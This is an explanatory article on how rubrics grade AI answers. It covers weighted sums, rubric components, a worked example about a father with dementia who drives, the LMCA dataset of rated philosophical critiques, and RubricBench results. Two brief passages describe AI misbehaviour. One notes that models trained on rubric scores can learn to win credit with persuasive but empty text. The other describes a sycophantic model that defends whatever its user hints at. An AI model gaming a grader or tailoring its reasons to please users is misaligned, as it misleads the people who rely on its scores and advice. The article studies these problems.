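# Why rubrics miss the quality of justifications in AI answers, and how rubric components are weighted

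## How a rubric turns an answer into a score

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading an answer. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays and presentations, and AI researchers use them to grade large language models' answers to open-ended questions. In AI research, a second language model, called the judge, usually does the grading. A judge can check fairly easily whether an answer mentions a given fact. It is harder to tell whether the final score also reflects the quality of the justification, the part of an answer that gives reasons for its conclusion, and researchers disagree about this.

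Some tasks need no rubric because a program can check the answer, either by comparing a calculation with the known result or by running code against test cases. Medical advice or a research report has no single right answer, and *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey that has not yet passed peer review, attributes the interest in rubrics to this gap. One alternative is to ask people which of two answers they prefer, but Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) argue in *PRBench*, a set of test questions from law and finance, that such preferences are coarse and hard to interpret. Another is to ask a model for a single overall mark, but then the standards stay hidden inside the model. A rubric puts the standards in writing, so an expert can read and dispute them.

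Rubrics come from schools and universities. James Popham recounts in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997) that specialists who scored students' compositions adopted the word "rubric", which had referred to the red headings in medieval manuscripts. The format's present form was strongly influenced by HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria that OpenAI released in May 2025. Rubric scores are now used both to benchmark models and to train them.

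### Writing the criteria

In a hypothetical example, a woman writes to a language model: "My father is 82 and has early dementia. He still drives to the shops, and he has asked me not to tell his doctor. Should I tell her?" An expert then writes ten criteria for grading the reply.

| No. | The response… | Component | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mentions the danger to other road users | Coverage | 2 |
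| 2 | mentions the danger to the father himself | Coverage | 2 |
| 3 | mentions the independence that driving gives him | Coverage | 2 |
| 4 | mentions his request for secrecy and the trust it involves | Coverage | 2 |
| 5 | mentions that some people with early dementia still drive safely | Coverage | 2 |
| 6 | mentions that a driving assessment can test his ability | Coverage | 2 |
| 7 | mentions that the law on reporting the condition differs from place to place | Coverage | 2 |
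| 8 | mentions other ways for him to reach the shops | Coverage | 2 |
| 9 | explains how the points it raises support its recommendation | Justification | 3 |
| 10 | explains why the recommendation holds despite the strongest point against it | Justification | 3 |

Criteria 1 to 8 measure coverage, or how many of the expected points an answer mentions. Criteria 9 and 10 concern the justification. The last column shows each criterion's nominal weight, which is the importance the expert assigns to it.

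Real rubrics look much like this, though most are longer. For PRBench, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 criteria each, for a total of 19,356 criteria. Each criterion has to test exactly one aspect of the answer, be something most readers would agree is true or false, and contain all the information a marker needs. No two criteria may overlap, and together they should cover everything in a perfect response. To set a weight, the professional first chooses one of six levels of severity, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level. In one finance task, on how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock, an answer earns 10 points for stating the formula for the liquidity ratio and 7 for advising the bank to use secured borrowing arranged in advance.

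Rubric designers choose the number of criteria by trial and error. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, settled on 30 per case after a pilot in which shorter lists missed core content and longer ones spread the grading across minor details.

Hiring experts to write rubrics is expensive, so language models write them too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question and label each one "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall". They then gave the first three labels weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on hospital decisions, gives its rubric-writing model two sample criteria, "Mentions precaution in clinical care", worth 7 points, and "Mentions wrong medication", worth minus 5. Both samples, like the first eight lines of the table, are about what an answer mentions.

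### The verdicts

Suppose the model replies as follows. This is answer A.

> You should tell the doctor. There are several things to consider. Your father could hurt other road users or himself. Driving gives him independence. He asked you to keep this private, and trust within a family matters. Some people with early dementia still drive safely, and a driving assessment can test whether he does. The law on reporting the condition varies from place to place. Taxis, buses and lifts from relatives could get him to the shops.

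The judge receives the question, the answer and the criteria, and marks each criterion "met" or "not met". Its instructions can be strict. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which grades medical answers, counts a criterion as met only if the answer states or clearly implies the required content and that content is correct. Related background is not enough, and ambiguous cases count as "not met". A judge with these instructions would mark the first eight criteria "met" for answer A and the last two "not met", because the answer names its eight points but doesn't connect any of them to the advice to tell the doctor.

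Many designers have the judge assess each criterion separately. *Autorubric*, an open-source grading tool (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), sends each criterion to the judge in its own call so that a good impression on one does not affect the next. Some rubrics also allow verdicts other than yes or no. For some components, the rubric in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives half credit for a partly met criterion and deducts half for an error.

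Akyürek and colleagues tested the reliability of judges by comparing them with human experts on the answers to 101 tasks. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 0.60 with the experts, and the experts reached 0.59 with each other, so the judge was about as good as a second expert. But two competent people would still differ on a fair number of verdicts, and a single verdict can decide a ranking. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative case with five equally weighted criteria and two replies to someone anxious about an interview. The judge credits the curt reply with an empathetic tone, and it beats the warm reply by 4/5 to 3/5.

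### The sum

What remains is aggregation, the rule that turns verdicts on single criteria into one score. The usual rule is a weighted sum:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores exactly 1. Answer A earns 8 × 2 = 16 points. The positive weights add up to 8 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 22, so the score is 16/22, or about 0.73. Doubling every weight would not change the score, because only the ratios between weights matter.

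In HealthBench and PRBench, weights run from −10 to +10, and negative weights mark faults, such as discussing a section of the US tax code that has no bearing on the question. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a company's test of its own medical assistant, includes an example in which a clinician reports that a patient with haemophilia keeps bleeding after treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for an instruction in the first sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and it deducts 10 if the answer never directs the user to emergency help. The assistant's answer mentioned fluids but met no other positive criterion, and it never directed the user to emergency help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25. For that one omission, the answer both missed 10 points and had 10 deducted,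 which may well be what the physicians intended for an emergency.

A score below zero is awkward to report, so graders clip it to zero, though at different stages. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues clips each answer's score. Akyürek and colleagues clip only the average over all answers, so a harmful answer's negative score can still lower a model's result.

Human markers with a checklist also give total marks close to a weighted sum of their verdicts on each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch studied 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions, for which teaching assistants had recorded these verdicts and a total mark. The data did not include the weights, so Rao and Callison-Burch estimated them by regression. For three of the four questions, a weighted sum accounted for at least 98.5 per cent of the variation in the marks.

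### Components, holistic grades and reference answers

A component is a group of criteria about one aspect of an answer. HealthBench assigns each criterion to one of five components: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. None is specifically about how well an answer's reasons support its conclusion, although individual criteria may touch on it. PRBench comes closer, with a component in its legal rubrics for applying the law to the facts and one in its finance rubrics for process transparency. The latter means that an answer should show formulas, reasoning steps or data so that another professional could check the work.

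The component score is the share of a component's criteria that an answer satisfies. Answer A meets 8 of 8 criteria for coverage and 0 of 2 for justification, but its single score of 0.73 doesn't show this difference. Benchmarks often refine this calculation. For example, a component may contain only criteria that describe faults for a given question, which leaves the usual formula with nothing to divide by, so Akyürek and colleagues measure where the answer's points fall between the lowest and highest possible totals.

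Holistic grading gives one overall judgement of the answer instead of adding up separate scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) places it at one end of a scale. Analytic rubrics, which score each dimension of quality separately, are in the middle. At the other end are atomic rubrics such as HealthBench, which break quality down into minimal yes-or-no propositions. The school rubrics that Popham describes mostly define several levels of quality for each criterion, so a marker decides how well an essay is organised, not just whether it is organised. Some methods mix these approaches. In one variant, Gunjal and colleagues give the judge the whole list of criteria and ask for a single mark from 1 to 10, which leaves the judge to weigh the criteria in a way nobody can inspect.

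A judge may also receive a reference answer, which is a sample solution to read alongside the rubric. Autorubric makes this optional. Reference answers can also help when the rubric is being written. Gunjal and colleagues gave them to the model that wrote their rubrics, then tested judges on pairs containing a practitioner-approved answer and a deliberately altered version of it. Judges preferred the approved answer more often when the rubric drew on a reference answer than when the model wrote the rubric without one.

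### A list and an argument

Now suppose that a second model answers the daughter's question. This is answer B.

> You should tell the doctor. Some people at your father's stage still drive well, so an early diagnosis doesn't show that he is unsafe. But neither of you can judge that reliably without a driving assessment, which his doctor can arrange only if she knows he drives. He asked you to keep this to yourself, and he will trust you less if you tell her. That would be a good reason to stay silent if this affected only him, but strangers on the road could also be hurt, and they haven't agreed to take that risk.

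Answer B mentions four of the eight expected points: the danger to others, the request for secrecy, the possibility that he still drives safely, and the assessment. It omits the danger to the father, his independence, the law and the alternatives to driving. Each point it mentions contributes to the argument, and the answer replies to the strongest objection, so the judge marks both justification criteria as met. The total is 4 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 14 points, and the score is 14/22, or 0.64.

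Answer A, the list, outscores answer B, the argument, by 0.73 to 0.64. Both give the same advice, so the conclusion doesn't explain the gap. Answer B gains 6 points for its reasoning and loses 8 for what it leaves out, and different weights could reverse the order. The ranking has some justification, since the law may require the daughter to report her father's condition and answer B doesn't mention this. But answer A tells the reader eight things about the decision without explaining why together they support telling the doctor.

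The result depends on compensation, a property of summed scores that lets easy criteria make up for a failed important one. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that the weighted sum assumes criteria contribute to quality independently and linearly. The driving assessment is therefore worth the same 2 points in answer A, where it is one item among eight, as in answer B, where the case for telling the doctor depends on it.

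## What a good justification is, and whether experts agree on it

Justification quality is how well an answer's stated reasons support its conclusion. Reasons can fall short because a premise is false, or because the premises are all true but lend the conclusion little support. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a prototype system for philosophical questions that stores each argument's premises separately from an explicit claim about how they jointly support the conclusion, so critics can attack that claim on its own. Answer B, for instance, argues that the father's wish for secrecy doesn't settle the matter, because his driving also puts strangers at risk and they haven't agreed to it. A reader may accept both premises and still doubt that a small risk to strangers outweighs the damage to a father's trust.

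### Telling it apart from other qualities

A correct conclusion can have a bad justification. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes gets the right answer, but the same method wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4. A conclusion can also be false despite a good justification. A doctor who sees normal sugar levels in a blood test has good reason to tell her patient that he doesn't have diabetes, but she will be wrong if the laboratory has swapped his sample with a healthy person's. Someone who grades only the final answer will credit the pupil and not the doctor, even though the doctor reasoned better.

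Coverage can also be high when the justification is poor. Suppose answer A began "You should not tell the doctor" and was otherwise unchanged. It would read no worse and still meet all eight coverage criteria. Its reasons fit both recommendations equally well, so they support neither. Answer B would contradict itself after the same change. Omitting a point against the conclusion does much more harm than omitting one more point in its favour, because the reader can't tell whether the conclusion would still hold.

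Clarity is also different from good justification. The argument "Nobody over 80 can drive safely. Your father is 82. So he cannot drive safely" is easy to understand, and its conclusion follows from its premises, but its first premise is false. A dense mathematical proof may take an afternoon to read and still justify its conclusion completely. But some clarity is necessary, since nobody can judge whether reasons support a claim without knowing what the claim is.

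Persuasiveness depends on the audience. Suppose a third answer tells the daughter about a neighbour's father who had the same diagnosis and ran over a child after his family kept quiet. The story might move her more than anything in answer B, but one accident is very weak evidence of how dangerous drivers with early dementia are. The difference between persuasion and evidence matters in practice because models trained on rubric scores can learn to earn credit with persuasive but empty text.

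The last distinction concerns faithfulness, or whether the stated reasons are what produced the answer. A model that tends to agree with its users might write answer B because the daughter hinted that she would like to tell the doctor. If she had hinted that she preferred silence, it would have defended silence just as fluently. The reasons in answer B still support its advice, but they don't explain why the model gave it. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar division from research on explainable AI, between systems whose explanations reflect their internal decision process and systems that supply evidence for a decision. A grader who sees only the text can assess the evidence but can't check the process. Good reasons may be enough for the daughter, who has to decide what to do, but someone who wants to predict the model's next answer needs faithful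 ones.

### Sorting explanations by what they contain

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues also offer a rubric for grading explanations, which they tried on about 26,000 examples written by people and six language models. It sorts explanations into three nested types by their parts. A commentary contains an action and a reason. A justification adds evidence. An argument adds emotional appeals and qualifiers, and is meant to persuade as well as explain.

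Each type also has to meet certain standards, which the evaluator checks starting with the lowest type. An explanation that lacks an action or a reason has no type, and the evaluation ends. If both are present, the evaluator checks six qualities: grammaticality, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. An explanation that fails any of these is a "bad commentary", and the evaluation ends there. Only an explanation that passes all six and contains evidence counts as a justification, and it is a good one if the evidence is plausible and consistent with human reasoning. An argument must also make its author's stance clear.

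This procedure defines a justification by its contents, so an explanation can count as one even if its evidence is bad. A sound but long-winded explanation may not count, because the evaluator stops at conciseness before looking at the evidence. This probably happens often, since Galvan-Sosa and colleagues found that a lack of conciseness was the main cause of low quality in the models' explanations. Their typology helps identify what kind of explanation a model tends to write. It gives much less information about how well the evidence supports the answer, which evaluators would need to rate directly.

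### A dataset of rated arguments

The most detailed attempt at such a rating is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), presented in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). It contains texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and people's ratings of how good the critiques are. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Many questions in these areas have no known answer and no accepted method for finding one. Cooper and colleagues assume that people can still evaluate the arguments. For example, nobody has settled whether utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for overall welfare, is true. But its supporters and opponents can both see that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is serious against the general theory, and nearly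 irrelevant if the defender has limited the theory to finite cases.

The dataset contains 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. The positions come from books, blogs, magazines, students' coursework and other sources, and language models wrote 478 of the critiques. To make the set difficult, the researchers generated many critiques by machine and picked from the ones their best model judges disagreed on. Six people gave 1,458 ratings, usually spending 5 to 15 minutes on a short text and its critique.

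Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | what proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | how well a reader can pin down its meaning after some effort |
| Dead weight | how much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
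| Single issue | whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | how good it is, all things considered |

Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength gives the share of their original confidence that a previously convinced reader should give up. Suppose a position gives X and Y independent chances of 50 per cent each, and either one would make Z true. The chance of Z is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent. Without X it drops to 50 per cent, a loss of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique refutes X completely, its strength is 1, and the reader should give up about a third of their confidence in Z.

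That product comes closest to justification quality as defined here, and its scoring rules exclude several related qualities. Appeals to authority don't count towards strength. Adding failed arguments to a successful one usually leaves the product unchanged, although it lowers correctness. Length alone therefore doesn't raise the product, whereas a checklist gives credit for each expected point. Raters start from the product to set the overall score, then adjust for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A perfect refutation in a rambling, error-filled critique might get an overall score of 0.5 instead of 1.

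In one example from the dataset, two critiques reach the same conclusion for different reasons and receive very different scores. The position they critique claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Both critiques conclude that the derivation fails. The first objects that the opening premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what someone believes. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The second objects that calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true includes the moral claim that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. It received 0.95, 1 and 1. All three raters gave the first critique full marks for clarity, so neither its conclusion nor its wording explains its low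 score.

LMCA covers only part of what a grader of AI answers has to do. Each of its critiques makes a single point against a text that the rater can see. Answer B has to reach a recommendation, weigh several considerations and reply to an objection, and raters who agree about single points may still disagree about a whole answer.

### How closely the raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of ratings with a weighted loss, which is 0 for identical ratings. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference between two raters on one score, the loss is

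$$0.5|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2|\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}| + 0.1|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.1|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.05|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}| + 0.05|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|$$

If the human reference rating for clarity is below 0.5, only overall quality and clarity count, with half the weight each, because the other scores mean little for a text the rater couldn't understand. The formula uses the product of centrality and strength because raters often can't tell how to divide a critique's weakness between the two. For example, an objection that a voting system violates some unimportant principle can count as a weak attack on the system or as a strong attack on something peripheral.

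The raters gave some of their scores independently. Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 critiques, and his ratings had an average loss of 0.139 against her first ratings. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had a loss of 0.208 on the same critiques. Two other raters had losses of 0.159 and 0.151 against Cooper on the critiques they had both rated with her, and GPT-5 again did worse on both sets.

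For a closer check, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated 43 and 23 of them. All six worked without seeing one another's scores. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were instructed to change a rating only for a reason to do with the argument, never just because others disagreed. Individual raters' losses against the final group average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, since the average includes each person's final ratings but not GPT-5's.

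Raters whose scores differ widely also discuss them outside this test. A rater who has overlooked something, such as another possible reading of the position, can add a revised rating, and the original stays on record. Many disputes in the test were about how to read a text or how much detail a refutation needs. Large gaps in correctness scores often arose because someone had misjudged the proportion of true claims by eye, and these were easy to resolve.

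Discussion brought nearly all of the raters' large disagreements to within 0.3, but three remained. In one, the position is that poverty doesn't reduce a person's freedom because only active interference can. The critique is that if one person is born without legs and the government removes another's at birth, it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the comparison. Another disagreement was about a proposal to enforce ethnic mixing in housing. The critique appeals to people's right to choose where they live, and the raters disagreed about whether the proposal's author had already taken this into account. Their scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70.

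### How well models match the experts

A model's loss can be high simply because it is generous. The average overall rating in the dataset is a little over 0.3, and someone who gave every critique that average would have a lower squared error than all but a few frontier models. Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a ranking error, which compares critiques of the same position. For two critiques with human ratings $r_i > r_j$ and model ratings $\hat r_i$ and $\hat r_j$, the error is

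$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r_i > \hat r_j \\ \tfrac{1}{2}(r_i - r_j) & \text{if } \hat r_i = \hat r_j \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if } \hat r_i < \hat r_j \end{cases}$$

Reversing critiques that a human rated 0.45 and 0.43 costs only 0.02, while reversing the two about Aunt Dahlia costs almost 1. The final figure is an average over the pairs for each position and then over positions. These are some of the results against Cooper's ratings, with lower numbers better in both columns:

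| Model | Ranking error | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.279 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.168 | 0.413 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |

Stronger models generally did better, but the margins of error on the ranking figures are close to 0.02, so the order of the top few is uncertain. Some individual mistakes were large. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique about Aunt Dahlia an overall score of 0.9, with 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. Cooper gave it 0 on all three, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. A judge that makes this mistake would reward an answer for naming a familiar fallacy that the text doesn't commit.

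Extended reasoning, in which a model produces a long chain of intermediate text before it answers, made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it. With extended reasoning, the ranking error fell in six pairs, rose in three and stayed the same in one, and the largest change was 0.015. Their best guess is that developers train this ability mostly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and that it carries over poorly to questions like these. But their standard prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without extended reasoning wrote out some reasoning. The models also date from 2025, so the result may not hold for later ones.

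The dataset has since grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, now reports a model's score as the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that is uniformly too generous therefore no longer loses points for it. Because human ratings contain some noise, even an ideal judge wouldn't reach 100. The benchmark's creators estimate a ceiling of about 85, based on the agreement between raters.

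Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine LMCA with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index and the other two tests 20 per cent each. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Perfect results on the other two tests would contribute 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. The best LMCA scores were still well below that test's estimated ceiling of 85, but index scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to begin reaching the LMCA ceiling within about a year.

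Researchers have also fine-tuned a judge on similar expert ratings, and Cooper and colleagues report that a model can rate a new critique fairly accurately if it receives the rubric and three rated critiques of the same position. These scores call for some caution, though, because a judge could do well by recognising a critique's style. Model-written critiques in the original dataset are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. The raters didn't see who had written each critique, but they could often guess.

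### What the agreement proves

The ratings are evidence that people can judge an argument separately from its conclusion. In the test with 52 critiques, raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. If they had scored it by whether they agreed with the conclusion, their scores should have been divided too.

Conformity doesn't explain all of the agreement either. Before she saw anyone else's scores, Cooper rechecked most of her own, and could compare them with the best models' judgements as she did so. Her average loss against the later group average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Part of that drop is automatic, because the group average includes her own final ratings, which presumably started from the rechecked ones. Still, she moved towards the others' judgement without talking to them, and she attributed most of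 the benefit to the rechecking itself and little to the models.

But agreement can't show that the raters are right. Four of the six co-wrote the dataset paper, the other two are thanked in it for helpful discussions, and all six used the same rubric. If they belong to the same school of thought, they may overlook the same problems. One critique in the dataset relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. Many people find this view attractive, but philosophers have raised well-known objections to it. Cooper and colleagues were unsure whether to rate such a critique by its first impression or in light of those objections. Raters who had all read the objections and found them convincing would all rate the critique lower, and they would agree partly because they had read the same work.

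Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation caused far more disagreement among raters than clashing intuitions or bottom-line views did. This could be because arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, but it could also be because the raters had similar intuitions. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. They didn't test this directly by having philosophers from rival traditions rate the same critiques without discussion.

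One person's judgement dominates the full dataset, so the problem is greater there than in the test set. Cooper rated 946 of the original 951 critiques and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the larger version. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used 747 of the human-written critiques to test its own models, and it also compared the models' scores with those of a single reference rater. A high score on such a test means that a model judges arguments much as one careful expert does.

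Experts' standards can also change over time. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised philosophical responses and discussed what generative AI could do. As they came to recognise its formal competence, they set sharper limits on what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. The sample is small, and the scholars may have been correcting a standard that was too loose. But a rubric written at the start of the study would have reflected a different idea of good philosophy from one written at the end.

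## Why checklists lose the quality of a justification

A rubric score can reflect the quality of a justification only if someone writes a criterion about it. The criterion has to express how reasons support a conclusion and fit good arguments that its writer didn't foresee. The judge then has to apply it correctly. The case against checklists is that each of these steps is prone to fail, and any one failure can keep the quality of the reasoning out of the score.

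The general problem was known in educational testing long before anyone graded language models. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick distinguished two ways a test can fail to measure what it claims to measure. It can leave out something important, which he called construct underrepresentation, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. An example of the second is a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers do badly. Messick thought every assessment has some of both faults. A list of coverage criteria would have plenty of both if someone took its score as a measure of reasoning, because it would ignore whether the points support the conclusion and would reward an answer for adding more of them. Coverage does belong in a measure of overall quality, so whether rewarding it is a fault depends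 on what the score is supposed to measure.

### The needed criterion may be missing

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much a judge's accuracy depends on who wrote the rubric. They chose 1,147 difficult pairs of answers from existing datasets in which people had marked one answer as better. A pair could be difficult because the worse answer was much longer, looked more polished or reached its conclusion through faulty steps. Experts then wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers. Most of these rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

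Seven models tried to pick the better answer in each pair, first with no rubric, then with a rubric they had written themselves, and then with the human-written one. The table gives the percentage they got right. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
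| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

AI judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves, a gap of about 26 points on average. Human graders also needed good rubrics, so the judges' own weaknesses don't explain the gap. On a sample of 100 pairs, people were right 92 per cent of the time with human rubrics and 61 per cent with rubrics written by Gemini. Extra computation didn't help much. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57 per cent however many rubrics the researchers generated for it, but reached 75 per cent with only two criteria from each human rubric.

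Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of generating rubrics with models and found that they recovered only 26 to 54 per cent of the criteria written by human experts. In one case, a user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes a rate of 3 per cent, without any support for that figure, over one that asks.

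The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because the pairs were deliberately difficult. Many of the missing criteria concern safety or whether a task is possible, so the experiment doesn't show how often criteria about reasoning are missing. But *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that, even without such difficult pairs, unmodified language models did badly at reproducing the human criteria in HealthBench and in a set of research questions, although examples from similar questions helped.

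The best evidence that this problem can be fixed comes from *Support Vector Rubrics* by Sun, Li and colleagues (2026). They argue that models write weak rubrics because they describe good answers in general terms, such as "clear" and "complete", when a judge needs criteria that separate two similar answers. In their method, a model compares pairs of better and worse answers and lists criteria that distinguish them. The method stores these criteria, fits weights to them, and generates more from the pairs it still ranks wrongly or only narrowly gets right. For each new question, it selects six of the stored criteria. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy on RubricBench was 59.0 per cent with self-written rubrics, 82.8 per cent with this method, and 83.1 per cent with human-written rubrics.

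Models can learn the missing criteria if they have enough comparisons. Sun and colleagues had more than 36,000, all from a dataset that also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. They removed overlapping text, but the method may still do worse on unfamiliar material. Ordinary preferences also mix the quality of the reasons with everything else readers like. To learn criteria for justification, a model would need pairs that differ mainly in how well the reasons support the conclusion, like the two critiques about Aunt Dahlia.

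Even a model that generates the right criterion may discard it. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) generated large pools of criteria for reviewing the documents behind business deals. The pools contained 87.6 per cent of the criteria in the experts' rubrics. The 60 criteria that the system chose without seeing those rubrics covered only 34.9 per cent, although a different 60 would have covered all the expert criteria in the pool. The system favours criteria that resemble many others, so it can easily drop an unusual but important one. The test had only four tasks, and a language model decided which criteria matched. Better selection may narrow the gap. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) report that scores from their generated rubrics align 9 per cent better with scores from expert rubrics than the best competing method's scores do.

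Expert rubrics are incomplete as well. Sadler's *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) notes that rubrics for university essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while a collection he assembled from published lists had more than 50. A marker may therefore find that an essay's decisive strength or weakness isn't on the list, and a marker who applies the rubric strictly can't count it. Rubrics for AI answers are less likely to have such gaps because they are often longer and apply to a single question, but their writers still have to guess what the answers will get right and wrong.

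### Support is a relation between claims

Zhang and colleagues, like Akyürek and colleagues, want each criterion to be atomic, meaning that it tests only one thing. This is useful because a judge can't give a clear yes or no if an answer meets only half of a criterion. But separate verdicts on a reason and a conclusion don't show whether the reason supports the conclusion.

Answer A, for instance, receives the same eight coverage verdicts whether it recommends telling the doctor or staying silent. Any formula that uses only those verdicts must therefore give both versions the same score, however it weights them.

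A sum also has trouble with reasons that work only in combination. Answer B says that neither the daughter nor her father can judge his driving without an assessment, and that his doctor can arrange one only if she knows he drives. Suppose, to simplify, that neither claim gives any reason to tell the doctor by itself, but that together they give a reason of value $v$. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be 1 if the answer makes the respective claim and 0 if it doesn't. The weights in a sum would then have to satisfy

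$$w_1 = 0, \qquad w_2 = 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = v > 0,$$

which is impossible. The correct value is $v s_1 s_2$, a product, and a weighted sum of two separate verdicts can't produce one.

Sadler calls such effects interactions and points out that they multiply quickly. Six criteria have 15 pairs and more than 40 larger combinations. The eight coverage criteria for the daughter's question have 28 pairs and 219 larger combinations. Most of these won't matter, but which ones do matter depends on the argument an answer makes, which the rubric's writer hasn't seen.

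This is a fault in measurement under Messick's principle of structural fidelity, which holds that the parts of a score should combine in the same way as the parts of the thing it measures. In his example, a summed score on a mathematics placement test lets a student's strength in some algebra skills hide a weakness in others. Separate minimum requirements for each skill might place students better. Similarly, an argument can fail if its conclusion depends on one false premise, even if all its other premises are true.

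In principle, an atomic criterion can test a relation between claims, such as whether one supports another. For example, "Uses the need for an assessment to argue for telling the doctor" is one statement that a judge can answer yes or no. In LMCA, raters score how strongly a critique refutes its target, which is a relation too.

Akyürek and colleagues' rules do make the quality of a justification awkward to include. To meet the criterion about the assessment, an answer has to mention the assessment and make a valid connection between it and the recommendation. An answer that mentions the assessment but draws the wrong conclusion fails, just like one that never mentions it. The rubric writer can add a separate criterion for the mention, but then the two criteria overlap, which the rules forbid. Testing only for the mention is simpler, so rules of this kind probably lead writers to do that.

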